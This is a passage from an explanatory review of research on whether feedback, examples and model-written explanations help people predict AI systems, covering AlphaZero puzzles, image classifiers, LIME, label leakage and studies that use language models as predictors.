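If a player has a steady one-in-three chance of solving each puzzle, the difference between two sets of only 12 puzzles will typically vary by about 2.3 puzzles through luck alone. Individually, three of the four gains could therefore easily be due to luck. The evidence for a real improvement is the first grandmaster's gain and the fact that all four scores went up.

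Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the standard error seems too small. Whole-number changes that fit these results give a standard error of at least about 0.32, so the average gain would be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero instead of 7. Chance would not usually produce a gain that large, but this calculation treats the 13 concepts as independent when they come from only four people. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and say that firm statistical conclusions would need a larger study.

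The 25% starting score is also a poor estimate of how often a world champion would match AlphaZero in an ordinary game, because the researchers looked for positions where even two versions of AlphaZero disagreed.

### A concept that got across and one that didn't

One grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles on a concept to solving two of four. In one of the early puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further up the board, provoking Black to push a pawn to drive it away, then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the cover around Black's king, which justifies a manoeuvre that looks like a waste of time. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, worth 9 points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, worth 6 together, and still have the better position. Without the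 pawn move, the same sacrifice would leave White in a lost position.

In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term aims, but acknowledge that it is unclear exactly what the positions have in common. This makes it hard to check what the grandmaster learned, because nobody can state the rule and test whether the grandmaster now follows it.

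The preprint also describes a grandmaster who failed to learn a concept about gaining space, which roughly means controlling more of the board. The theme of space probably wasn't the obstacle, because the researchers also link the successfully learned concept to space. They suggest that overthinking may have affected some answers, and that puzzles and concepts may have differed in difficulty. Each phase had only about four puzzles per concept, so a failure to improve is weak evidence that a concept can't be taught.

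### Whether the grandmasters learned AlphaZero's concepts

Schut and colleagues give several reasons to think the grandmasters' gains came from learning. The grandmasters improved on puzzles they had not seen, and the researchers split the puzzles at random, so they didn't make the later ones easier by design. The players' comments suggest that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans, even ones they found unnatural. The student network also learned less from random AlphaZero positions than from the chosen examples, which shows that the examples contain something specific to learn.

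But the grandmasters had no equivalent comparison group. Nobody took both tests without studying AlphaZero's lines in between, or studied random AlphaZero positions instead. Some of the gain could therefore come from familiarity with the format or from an easier second set of puzzles. The study phase also gave the players delayed feedback by showing them the answers to puzzles they had just attempted. The design can't separate the effect of knowing AlphaZero's move from that of seeing the analysis behind it.

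Schut and colleagues also suggest that the study phase may only have primed the players to look for complicated and counterintuitive moves. They think this is less likely with top players, who routinely search for such moves anyway. This reply is reasonable but may be incomplete. The puzzles were unusual, and a player could have noticed during the study phase that the natural move was often wrong. Rejecting the first move that came to mind would then raise the score even if the player hadn't grasped the concepts, much as someone could predict Vicki better by learning its most common answers. The same habit would lead to worse moves in ordinary positions, where the natural move is often right.

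### Predicting a system and coming to agree with it

The researchers asked the grandmasters which move they would play themselves, rather than which move they expected AlphaZero to play. This measures how often the players agreed with AlphaZero. Even a large study of this kind with a good comparison group would not show whether they had become better at predicting it. Lage and colleagues did test prediction, by asking workers what the agent would do. Participants in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) also predicted an agent's next action, before and after reading an explanation.

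How often players choose the same move as AlphaZero can understate or overstate how well they predict its choices. In one of the published examples, most players would use a rook to continue an attack on the enemy king, while AlphaZero withdraws its queen and starts a slow regrouping on the other side of the board. A player who has studied AlphaZero might correctly predict the withdrawal and still choose the attack, perhaps because the slow plan is too hard for a human to carry out. AlphaZero's moves are also usually very good, so players who get better at chess will tend to agree with it more often, even if they trained with a human coach and never saw one of its games.

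Agreement still helps with prediction. A player who matches AlphaZero on 47% of positions can predict it at least that well by projecting their own choice onto it. They might do a little better, since the marking rejected correct moves with faulty reasoning. If the grandmasters' gains are real, they probably raised the baseline on positions of this kind.

But the puzzles treated AlphaZero's move as the right answer, so players could not show that they knew where it goes wrong. The workers who practised on Vicki had to predict its wrong answers too. Researchers could run a similar test in chess by including positions where a stronger program has found an error in AlphaZero's play, and asking players both what they would do and what AlphaZero would do. Players who had only improved at chess would choose better moves themselves but would fail to predict AlphaZero's errors.

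### Similar images as a guide

Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, used a classifier that sorted photographs by whether they were related to baseball. Most of the unrelated photographs showed other sports. For each of 60 photographs, 149 Mechanical Turk workers gave their own label and predicted the classifier's, then were shown the classifier's label.

The photographs came in three blocks of 20. In the second and third blocks, one group continued as before, while the other also saw the four photographs closest to the one in question, as measured by the classifier's internal features. These "neighbours" give some idea of what the classifier treats as similar. They are simpler guidance than AlphaZero's lines. They stayed on screen during the predictions, so the experiment tests whether they help while visible, not what people retain afterwards.

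| Average correct predictions out of 20 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback only | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Feedback, with neighbours from block 2 | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |

By the last block, the group shown neighbours predicted 1.5 more photographs out of 20 correctly than the group given feedback alone, a statistically reliable difference. However, the classifier was right on exactly 14 photographs in each block, so always predicting that it would be right would have scored 14. Measured against that strategy, the group with neighbours ended with a skill of only 0.05, and the group with feedback alone ended at −0.2. People in the feedback-only group labelled about 98% of the photographs correctly themselves, and would have done better by giving their own label as the prediction every time. Feedback doesn't always produce gains like those on Vicki, and an earlier experiment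 by some of the same researchers also found that people didn't learn to predict an image classifier over several trials.

People who saw the neighbours predicted the classifier's choice better than people who didn't when most of the neighbours belonged to the category it chose, and worse when few did. The researchers had deliberately included many photographs whose neighbours came from the other category, so misleading cases were probably more common than in ordinary use. Still, people seem to have treated the neighbours as a direct clue to the answer, without reliably recognising when the clue was bad.

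Seeing the neighbours also made people worse at labelling the photographs themselves. The group shown neighbours labelled 98.9% correctly in the first block, before any neighbours appeared, then 92.4% in the second and 93.4% in the third. The other group stayed at about 98%. On one photograph, 56% of those who saw neighbours gave the right label, compared with 99% of those who didn't. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people had "mechanomorphized" their own judgement, meaning they had begun to judge images more as the machine does.

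A grandmaster who chooses moves more like AlphaZero's should play better chess, because AlphaZero is the stronger player. But the baseball workers were far more accurate than the classifier on these photographs, so any shift towards its way of grouping them was likely to introduce errors. A study that records only predictions would miss such errors. They matter most where people are supposed to check a system's work, because a checker whose judgements have shifted towards the system's outputs is less likely to notice its mistakes.

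### Forecasting a model's scores with an assistant

An AI assistant can also select the evidence and present its own analysis of it, rather than the target model's. *LITMUS (RE)AGENT* (Mittal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that forecasts how well a language model will do on a task in a language for which published results may be missing. For example, a user might ask how well GPT-4o writes code from instructions in Bengali. The assistant searches papers for related results, compares the languages involved, and returns an estimate with its reasoning. It predicts an overall score, which is coarser than predicting individual answers.

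Four students and four people with experience in language technology tried the new assistant. They first forecast five code-writing scores with general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, then five others with the assistant, though two of the experienced participants didn't finish the second set. Average confidence rose from 2.6 to 3.4 on a scale from 0 to 5, and participants rated the justification for their forecasts a point higher on a five-point scale. Of the seven who compared the two phases, five thought the assistant had made their predictions more accurate. The students took about 14 minutes per question with the assistant, up from 6 with the chatbots.

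The participants entered a number for every question, but Mittal and colleagues don't report how close those numbers came to the true scores, so these results don't show that the participants' forecasts improved. Everyone also used the assistant second and on different questions, so familiarity with the task or easier questions could explain some of the higher ratings.

The paper's accuracy figures are for the AI systems working alone. On a separate benchmark of 1,500 questions, about half of which ask for a score, the assistant's numerical forecasts were off by about 10 points out of 100 on average, compared with about 16 for GPT-4.1 answering directly. On code-writing, the subject of the human study, the assistant's average error was 14.2 points and GPT-4.1's was 39.8. Participants who copied the assistant's estimates might therefore have become more accurate, and participants reported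 relying on its output more often than on the chatbots'.

The participants' growing confidence may have been misplaced. The researchers asked participants how surprised they would be if a forecast was wrong by five points, and the share answering "very surprised" rose from 7.5% with the chatbots to 25.7% with the assistant. Mittal and colleagues count this as an improvement, but a five-point error shouldn't surprise anyone who relies on a system that is off by 14 points on average in this kind of task. A few very large errors raise that average, so the typical error is smaller. Scoring the forecasts that participants had already written down would show whether their extra confidence was justified.

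## Explanations of the model's behaviour

Feedback and selected examples show people what a model does and leave them to work out why. An explanation is supposed to give the reason, which people could then apply to new inputs. In most experiments so far, explanations have made little measurable difference to how well people predict a model's behaviour. They can also make people much more confident in their predictions while hardly improving them.

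### What the explanations contain

Many explanations mark the parts of an input that influenced the output. LIME, which Hase and Bansal tried on income records, makes many slightly altered copies of the input, runs the model on them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. For the film review that began "Pretty much sucks", it gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment" and a negative one to "sucks". A related method, integrated gradients, adds up how sensitive the output is to each feature as the input gradually changes from a neutral starting point to the real input.

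Highlights like these can be uninformative for language models. GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", and the usual methods tend to pick out "from", the word just before. That accounts for the "-ing" but not for the choice of verb. Yin and Neubig therefore explained why GPT-2 preferred one word to another. In one version, they erased each input word in turn and calculated

weight of the erased word = (drop in the score of "barking") − (drop in the score of "crying").

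Contrastive explanations show which input words led a model to predict one word, such as "barking", rather than another, such as "crying". An input word gets a high weight if removing it lowers the probability of "barking" more than that of "crying". They highlight "dog" when the alternative is "crying" and "stop" when it is "walking".

For models that process pictures, an attention map shows how much weight the attention mechanism puts on each part of the image or question. Grad-CAM produces a heat map of the image regions that contributed most to a particular answer.

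Other explanations show people similar examples, like the neighbouring photographs in the baseball experiment. Hase and Bansal built a "prototype" network that classifies a review by finding the stored example closest to it in the network's internal representation, and shows people that example. For the "Pretty much sucks" review, the example was "*Murders by Numbers* isn't a great movie, but it's a perfectly acceptable widget."

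Language models can also explain their answers in words. A chain-of-thought explanation is reasoning the model writes out before it answers, and a post-hoc explanation is a justification it writes afterwards. Either kind may be an inaccurate account of how the model reached its answer, but it might still help people predict what the model will do next.

### Simulatability gain and label leakage

Simulatability gain is people's accuracy at predicting the model with an explanation minus their accuracy without it:

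G = a(with) − a(without).

If people predict 60% of a model's outputs correctly without explanations and 70% with them, the gain is 10 percentage points. Subtracting the baseline avoids crediting the explanations for outputs that people could have guessed from the input alone.

The gain can still be misleading if the explanation gives away the output, a problem called label leakage. Hase and colleagues (2020) give the example of a model asked what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, with the options passing out, death and exhaustion. The model explained that "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted." Anyone who reads this can pick "exhaustion" as the model's answer without learning anything about how the model handles other questions.

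Leakage inflates the gain. Suppose a model explains its answers to 100 questions and reveals the answer in 90 of the explanations.

| Explanations | Questions | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the answer away | 90 | 72 (80%) | 90 (100%) | +20 points |
| Don't give it away | 10 | 8 (80%) | 6 (60%) | −20 points |
| All | 100 | 80 (80%) | 96 (96%) | +16 points |

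The overall gain of 16 points looks impressive, but explanations that don't state the answer make people worse at predicting it. Hase and colleagues' leakage-adjusted measure calculates the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and takes the plain average:

LAS = ½ (G(leaking) + G(non-leaking)).

Here LAS is ½ (20 − 20) = 0. The 90 leaking explanations no longer outweigh the other ten.

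Hase and colleagues class an explanation as leaking if a predictor who sees it without the question can name the model's output. This test is rough, because a predictor who learns nothing from the explanation will still guess right about a third of the time when there are three options. The average of the two groups' gains also gives half its weight to the leaking group, where the gain may come entirely from reading off the answer. Reporting the two gains separately, as in the table, is therefore more informative.

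Hase and colleagues estimate that explanations written by people leak the answer about 85% of the time on one set of commonsense questions, and about 97% on a set that asks how two sentences are logically related. They don't consider this a fault, since a good explanation will often mention its conclusion. But when Mechanical Turk workers rated explanations from 1 to 5, leakage predicted high ratings better than whether the explanation and question together allowed a correct prediction.

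Researchers can also avoid leakage by testing people on inputs other than the ones explained. In counterfactual simulation, people can even see the explanation while they predict, because it is about the original input and usually doesn't refer to the changed one.

### Highlights, rules and similar examples

Hase and Bansal tested LIME, prototypes and three other methods. Anchor finds a few words or features that make the output very likely to stay the same as long as they are present. The decision boundary method edits the input step by step until the output changes. The composite method combines the other four. The table gives the change in students' accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw explanations. Each response counts in two columns, once by type of data and once by type of test.

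| Method | Film reviews | Income records | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

The margins of error range from 8 to 13 points. Only two of the table's 20 comparisons are statistically significant, LIME on income records and prototypes in counterfactual simulation. At the usual 5% threshold, about one would be significant by chance even if no method worked, so two is weak evidence. All five changes in counterfactual simulation are positive, which might mean that explanations help when people can see them next to the input, or that people do better when they take the same test a second time.

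Individual items show why some explanations helped. LIME and the prototype method both helped students predict the network's output on the "Pretty much sucks" review, where the edit replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and left "funny" in place. Students could see that the words that mattered to the network had barely changed. Five out of six correctly predicted that it would still class the review as positive, up from three.

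The explanations helped much less with the review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", which the network classified as positive. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", among other changes, and the network classified it as negative. Anchor's rule was that "bittersweet" made a positive output likely, so students couldn't use it to predict the output for a review without that word. LIME gave tiny weights to all the words it listed, including those that changed. Students got only 7 of 13 predictions right after seeing the explanations.

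Students rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the output, from 1 to 7. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so the ratings were little help in identifying explanations that improved predictions. The composite explanations were among the highest rated, even though they didn't reliably improve predictions.

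Chandrasekaran and colleagues found no significant benefit from any of the explanations of Vicki they tested, whether or not workers also got feedback. The explanations were attention maps, Grad-CAM, and a bar chart of Vicki's confidence in its top five answers, with the answers hidden. With about 14 workers in each group, the study could easily have missed a gain of several points. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they noticed that they easily saw patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

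Heat maps helped people predict Colin and colleagues' classifier of huskies and wolves, described earlier. That classifier relies on the background, which a heat map can show clearly because the rule is about where in the picture to look. On everyday photographs, the heat maps didn't help overall. A heat map shows where a classifier finds its evidence but not how it interprets that evidence, which may be why the maps helped only in simpler cases.

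Highlighting words as an explanation had a small positive effect in Yin and Neubig's study. Their graduate students predicted GPT-2's choice between two words correctly 61.4% of the time without explanations and between 63.1% and 65.6% of the time with them. The students made 800 predictions for each type of explanation, so the margin of error for the difference from the baseline is about 5 points if the predictions were independent. Accuracy was about 1.5 points higher with contrastive highlights than with ordinary ones. Yin and Neubig report this advantage as significant after adjusting for differences between students and between word pairs, but in the raw data it is only 12 or 13 predictions out of 800.

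The highlights did little to help students predict GPT-2's mistakes, where they most needed help. When GPT-2 had picked the wrong word, students were right 48% of the time without explanations and between 47% and 52% of the time with them. Students had some sense of when an explanation was useful. With one kind of contrastive highlight, they were right 70.5% of the time when they called the highlight useful and 53.7% of the time when they didn't. Part of this difference may come from easy sentences, where the prediction is obvious and the explanation seems to make sense.

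### Changing an output without being able to predict it

Short tests may not give people enough chance to use an explanation. Arora and colleagues gave participants much more by letting them edit hotel reviews during practice and see the classifier's output, its confidence and the highlighted words update within seconds. Participants had up to three minutes per review to switch the classifier's output between "genuine" and "fake" without altering the experience the review described. On average, they saw the classifier's output for 225 different versions of the reviews over the session.

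The 173 participants still predicted the classifiers' outputs barely better than chance. The table covers both classifiers, a simple one that adds up a weight for each word and one based on BERT. Participants made every prediction without seeing an explanation for that review, so the results measure what they had learned from earlier ones.

| Classifier | Explanation during practice | Correct predictions | Test reviews whose output people managed to change |
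|---|---|---|---|
| Word weights | none | 53.1% | 15.0% |
| Word weights | the weights themselves | 54.5% | 16.0% |
| BERT | none | 57.1% | 12.4% |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| BERT | integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| BERT | word weights from a simple imitation of BERT | 60.5% | 21.3% |
| BERT | the same, plus a list of the strongest words | 55.7% | 31.6% |

None of the differences in prediction is statistically significant. But the list, which gave the 20 words most strongly associated with each category, more than doubled people's success at changing BERT's output, even though they could no longer see the list during the test. These participants had therefore learned something about the model. People can sometimes change an output by knowing a few words that push it in the right direction, but to predict one they have to weigh all the words in the review against each other. Arora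 and colleagues use this point to argue that editing tests are a more sensitive measure of understanding.

### What a language model's explanation implies

Language models' explanations of their own answers seem better suited to prediction because they can give a general reason in plain words. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, people will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. In their 2023 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Chen and colleagues say an explanation has counterfactual simulatability if it lets people correctly infer the model's outputs on a variety of related inputs.

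Explanations can be scored on precision and generality. Precision is the share of related questions on which the answer people infer from the explanation matches the model's real answer, counting only questions where people can infer one. Generality is 1 minus the average similarity between the questions for which people can infer an answer. The explanation "humans don't eat meat" is more general than "Muslims don't eat pork" because it lets people infer answers to a wider range of questions.

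Chen and colleagues studied models' explanations of their answers to StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several facts to answer. For each explanation, they had language models write roughly ten related questions. Three Mechanical Turk workers then judged what answer to each related question, if any, followed from the explanation, using their own knowledge only to fill gaps. The judgement can still be subjective. When a model had compared average lifespans to decide whether a monkey would outlive a human, some workers thought this implied an answer to a question about turtles and sharks, while others thought it didn't because the explanation gave no lifespans for those animals.

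Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, with no clear difference between chain-of-thought and post-hoc explanations. Workers' ratings of how plausible an explanation was barely correlated with its precision (about 0.02), so training a model to produce explanations that people like may not make it more predictable.

The 80% precision is not a simulatability gain, because nobody made predictions without the explanations. It also covers only the questions for which workers could infer an answer, about 59% of the total. If workers guessed at random on the rest, their overall accuracy would be 0.59 × 80% + 0.41 × 50%, or about 68%.

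### The January 2026 study of self-explanations

In January 2026, Hong and Roth added the missing comparison between predictions made with and without explanations, using GPT-4, by then an old model. Their 28 volunteers were students from bachelor's to doctoral level, and 18 gave themselves the highest rating for familiarity with language models. In the first phase, they saw a StrategyQA question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. In the second, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, either chain-of-thought or post-hoc.

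The researchers created follow-up questions in seven ways, because they suspected that the choice of questions affects how useful explanations appear. Three language models wrote some of the questions. For the rest, the researchers altered the original question, for example by adding one or two relevant facts or replacing "all" with "some". The table gives people's accuracy on 100 questions of each type. The last column shows how often a predictor would be right by repeating the model's original answer. This figure was calculated from the full collection of questions, not just those that people saw, so it is only a rough guide.

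| Follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation | Change (points) | Repeating the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 | 50% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +1 | 48% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 | 48% |
| Reverses an assumption | 36% | 40% | +4 | 47% |
| Adds relevant facts | 76% | 82% | +6 | 65% |
| Replaces the key term with a related one | 76% | 80% | +4 | 60% |
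| Strengthens or weakens a word such as "all" | 82% | 84% | +2 | 60% |
| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% | +2.0 | 54% |

The overall gain of two points is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, and Hong and Roth don't report a significance test. If people answered the same 700 questions in both phases, as the published screenshots suggest, the gain would be statistically significant only if fewer than about 60 predictions changed between right and wrong in either direction, which would require people to be very consistent. The gains for individual question types are even less certain, since the margin of error with 100 questions is around 10 points.

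All participants first made predictions without explanations, and no group made them twice without explanations. Some of the small gain could therefore come from seeing the question a second time.

People did best when the follow-up was nearly the same as the original question. They usually expected GPT-4 to give the same answer, and it often did, so an explanation could add little. On the questions written by language models, people averaged 53% in both phases, barely above chance, even though the models had been told to write questions whose answers they could confidently guess from the original answer.

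Results were worst on questions that reversed an assumption. One original question asked whether you could replace the pins in a bowling alley with Dustin Hoffman's Oscars, and GPT-4 answered no. The follow-up asked whether you could do so if the Oscars had the size, shape and weight of standard pins. GPT-4's explanation for its first answer mentioned shape and weight, which would no longer be obstacles, but also that Oscars are awards with a different purpose and that the game would probably damage them. A reader can't tell which of these reasons would determine the new answer.

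The study's instructions may have contributed to the poor scores on these questions. Their example of good reasoning was that the model will probably give the opposite answer if the follow-up reverses a condition. Participants who followed this advice would have been wrong whenever GPT-4 kept its original answer. GPT-4's answer changed on about 53% of these questions in the full collection, so the advice would explain a score of 36% only if its answer changed less often on the questions in the human study. The instructions also said the explanation covered the model's reasoning for the follow-up question, but in the published example it covers the original question. Participants who took this literally might have mistaken the explanation's last line, "So the answer is no", for the answer they were supposed to predict.

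Participants' written comments suggest that explanations tended to help when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up question. One participant, for instance, read about programmes that provide free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils and applied this to a question about how many pupils are guaranteed lunch. But explanations could mislead people. In one case, GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that it would answer that police officers are in danger. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive detail that doesn't determine the model's answer and can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

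Hong and Roth conclude that self-explanations help people predict the model, but their data are equally consistent with a small benefit and with none. They acknowledge that the human study was too small to measure small effects well. Language models that made the same kind of predictions gained much more from the explanations, but this does not establish whether people benefit.

### Confidence that outruns accuracy

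Confidence changed far more than accuracy. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants' average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 (a little above "moderately confident") without explanations to 4.38 (between "confident" and "very confident") with them. With explanations, they still got more than a third of the predictions wrong.

The Brier score can show how much this might worsen predictions. Hong and Roth didn't ask for probabilities, so suppose that the first level of confidence means being 70% sure of each prediction and the second means being 90% sure. With 61.4% of predictions correct, the first gives a Brier score of 0.614 × 0.3² + 0.386 × 0.7², or about 0.24. With 63.4% correct, the second gives 0.634 × 0.1² + 0.366 × 0.9², or about 0.30. Lower scores are better, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. On these assumptions, predictions would be slightly better than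 always saying 50% without explanations, and worse with them.

People decide how closely to check a model partly by how sure they are of what it will do. A company testing a chatbot might skip a group of questions because the chatbot's explanations make its answers seem easy to predict. If the explanations have raised the testers' confidence without improving their predictions, the testers will check less and miss more errors than if they had read no explanations.

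The averages don't show whether confidence rose mostly on correct predictions. If it did, the explanations would have helped people know when to trust their own judgement, which is valuable even if accuracy stays the same. Hong and Roth don't report confidence separately for right and wrong predictions, but with an average of 4.38, participants must have been fairly confident about many of their mistakes. Even if every correct prediction had the maximum rating of 5, the wrong ones would have averaged about 3.3, higher than the overall average before the explanations.

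### Understanding the concepts but not the next move

Explanations can also improve what people say about a system without improving their predictions. *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2024) studied an AI agent that plays a larger version of noughts and crosses, in which players need four in a row on a board of 36 squares. Each square's score is the agent's chance of winning minus its chance of losing, as estimated by a neural network. The 69 participants, who had never taken a course in AI, watched three games and predicted 17 of the agent's moves.

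Everyone in this study saw charts of the scores, so it compares two sets of explanations and has no group that saw none. A development team had redesigned the original display to suit people with a wider range of problem-solving styles. The 35 people who used the new version could see the exact chances behind each score and a list of the five squares the agent had rated highest on its previous turn.

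The researchers scored participants' written comments for correct and incorrect ideas about the agent. For example, a participant earned 15 points for noticing that the agent ignores its opponent's moves and lost 15 for claiming that it learns. The group with the new display averaged 129 points, compared with 109 for the group with the original. But their predictions were slightly worse, with an average error of 0.126 compared with 0.113. The error was based on the difference between the agent's scores for the predicted move and the move it made.

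The list of five squares seems to have caused some of the errors. It described the previous turn, and the opponent had moved since. Before one move in the first game, the square the agent was about to choose wasn't on the list. Twenty of the 34 people with the original display predicted it correctly, compared with 8 of the 35 who had the list. On other turns the list was still a good guide and improved predictions.

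The evidence is too weak for a firm conclusion that the new display improved understanding or that it harmed prediction. Hamid and colleagues tested only for an improvement in concept scores, which gave a p-value of 0.049. A test for a difference in either direction would have given about 0.098, close to the 0.089 for the difference in prediction error. In addition, the concept score counts every mention of an idea, so people who wrote more could score higher.

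Still, it makes sense that people could describe the agent correctly without being able to predict its moves. People with the new display were more likely to write that the agent picks squares with high scores, which is true. But to predict the next move, they would also need to work out which square will have the highest score after the opponent has moved, and that calculation takes place inside the neural network.

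### Whether the explanations or the tests are at fault

These results may mean that current explanations contain little that would help anyone predict a model. Much of the evidence from individual cases fits this. Anchor's rule stopped applying once the word "bittersweet" was gone, and GPT-4's reasons for rejecting the Oscars weren't enough to determine what it would say about modified ones. In Chen and colleagues' study, even when an explanation seemed to imply an answer to a question, the answer people inferred was wrong about a fifth of the time.

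But some explanations that failed to help people contained plenty of useful information. In the Vicki study, a small neural network given Grad-CAM heat maps predicted failures better than one given the photographs, yet workers who saw such heat maps did no better than those who didn't. Arora and colleagues' simple imitation of BERT, which just added up word weights, matched BERT's output on 88% of a large set of hotel reviews. People who had practised with those weights predicted BERT's output correctly only 60.5% of the time, or 55.7% if they also had the list of strongest words. In these cases, the explanations failed because people couldn't remember or combine the information.

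Explanations may still help, but the tests may be too short and too noisy to show it. The tests are certainly noisy. If people start at 60% accuracy, an experiment needs about 1,500 independent predictions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of five percentage points, and more than 9,000 for a gain of two. Hase and Bansal had around 200 responses for each method and type of data, and Hong and Roth had 700 in each phase. In forward simulation, Hase and Bansal's students also had to remember the explained examples, which some found difficult.

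Noise can hide a gain of a few points, but it is unlikely to hide a large one. In Arora and colleagues' experiment, the largest estimated gain from any explanation was 3.4 points over the group without explanations, and the top of its margin of error was below 9 points. Feedback alone had raised accuracy at predicting Vicki's exact answers by about 30 points, though on a different model and task. Arora and colleagues' sessions were also fairly long, at 90 minutes, so lack of time is a less convincing explanation for the absence of a large gain there than in the other studies.

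Explanations probably help when they convey a simple rule that people can apply in their heads, such as "snow in the background means wolf", and otherwise help little if at all. The significant result for LIME also fits this view, since an income record has only a few features to track, whereas a film review can use any words. A fair test of language models' self-explanations would need several thousand predictions, a control group that makes the same predictions twice without explanations, and a record of how confident people were when they were wrong.

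## Language models as predictors in place of people

An experiment needs thousands of predictions to detect a gain of two percentage points, and people are slow and expensive. Researchers therefore increasingly use a machine predictor, usually a language model that reads what a participant would read and does the same prediction task. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 target models with five machine predictors on 7,000 pairs of inputs, with and without explanations. This took about 1.26 million predictions, compared with the 1,400 made by the 28 volunteers in Hong and Roth's study.

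In *ALMANACS*, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) were early to automate the whole test, using GPT-4 to predict how two small open models would answer yes/no questions on 12 topics related to AI safety. They point out that developers who rely on human participants can't automatically tune an explanation method by trying hundreds of settings. People also couldn't check explanations for every neuron of even a 2019 language model.

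### What the substitution assumes

How closely a machine predictor has to resemble people depends on its use. To estimate the human baseline, the predictor must be about as accurate as people are. To estimate how much an explanation helps people, its accuracy must rise by about as much as theirs when it is given the explanation. If an explanation raises people's accuracy from 60% to 70% and the predictor's from 80% to 90%, the predictor gives the right gain but overestimates the baseline by 20 percentage points. To choose between explanation methods, the predictor only needs to rank them in the same order as people would.

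Mills and colleagues tested whether their GPT-4 predictor could use a good explanation by giving it explanations known to be correct, and its predictions improved. They also compared its results with human evaluations and found them broadly consistent, with some disagreements. They recommend using the automated test alongside human studies, not in place of them. The comparison with human evaluations was not very demanding, because none of the four explanation methods they tried did better than no explanation when averaged over all the topics. If explanations do little to help either GPT-4 or people and the error bars are wide, the two sets of results will usually look consistent.

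### How often a language model and people make the same prediction

Hong and Roth compare people with a language model more directly. On the questions that their volunteers answered, a language model judge made the same yes/no prediction as people 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% of the time with them. Two predictors tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. With that as the comparison value, the skill formula gives agreement scores of only 0.20 without explanations and 0.18 with them. If people and the judge both leaned towards the same answer, they would agree more than 50% of the time by chance, and the true scores would be lower.

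A judge that matches people 60% of the time is hard to assess without knowing how often two people agree with each other. If two volunteers were each right 61.4% of the time and their errors were independent, they would agree on only about 53% of questions. The judge could therefore resemble the average participant as much as another participant does. But even a judge that reproduces one participant's answers well, including the errors, may not accurately predict the group's average accuracy or how much explanations improve it.

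The judges and the people differed a lot on those averages. Hong and Roth used a weaker and a stronger judge. The table compares both judges with people on the average gain from explanations and on one type of follow-up question, which adds relevant facts to the original.

| Predictor | Accuracy without explanations, questions with added facts | Average gain from explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker judge | 40.5% | about 31 points |
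| Stronger judge | 62.7% | about 15 points |
| People | 76% | 2 points |

The judges' figures cover more questions and target models than the human ones, which may explain part of the difference, but the difference is still very large. The stronger judge's best score without explanations on any type of question was 62.7%, and people beat that on three of the seven types. The judges started lower, so they had more room to improve.

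The judges may also have had a slightly different task from people, who had to answer every question. Hong and Roth report how often the judges guessed, which implies that they could decline to. If a declined question counts as an error, that could explain how the weaker judge scored below 50% on questions with two possible answers. Some of its gain would then come from guessing more often once it had an explanation.

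In this study, a researcher who had used only the language model judges would have concluded that explanations help a great deal, although the human results are consistent with no benefit.

### Self-explanations and machine predictors

Mayne and colleagues used newer target models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Most of their questions came from tables of records. For example, a target model might classify a patient as having heart disease or not, based on a description, and generate an explanation for its answer. The predictor then had to predict how the same model would classify another patient from the same dataset whose record differed in at most two features. Using real records avoids the strange inputs that artificial edits can produce.

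Their measure, normalised simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (a(with) − a(without)) / (1 − a(without)).

NSG is the skill formula with the predictor's accuracy without explanations as the comparison value. If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 81%, it gains 11 of the 30 points it was missing, so its NSG is about 37%.

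Explanations improved predictions for all 18 target models. Averaged over the five predictors, accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 points, and NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The benefit varied with the subject, from an NSG of 6.0% on moral dilemmas about self-driving cars to 42.8% on diabetes records. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because the target models don't always give the same answer twice. For Qwen3-32B, Mayne and colleagues measured an NSG of 35.6%, while a perfect predictor would have reached 77.8%.

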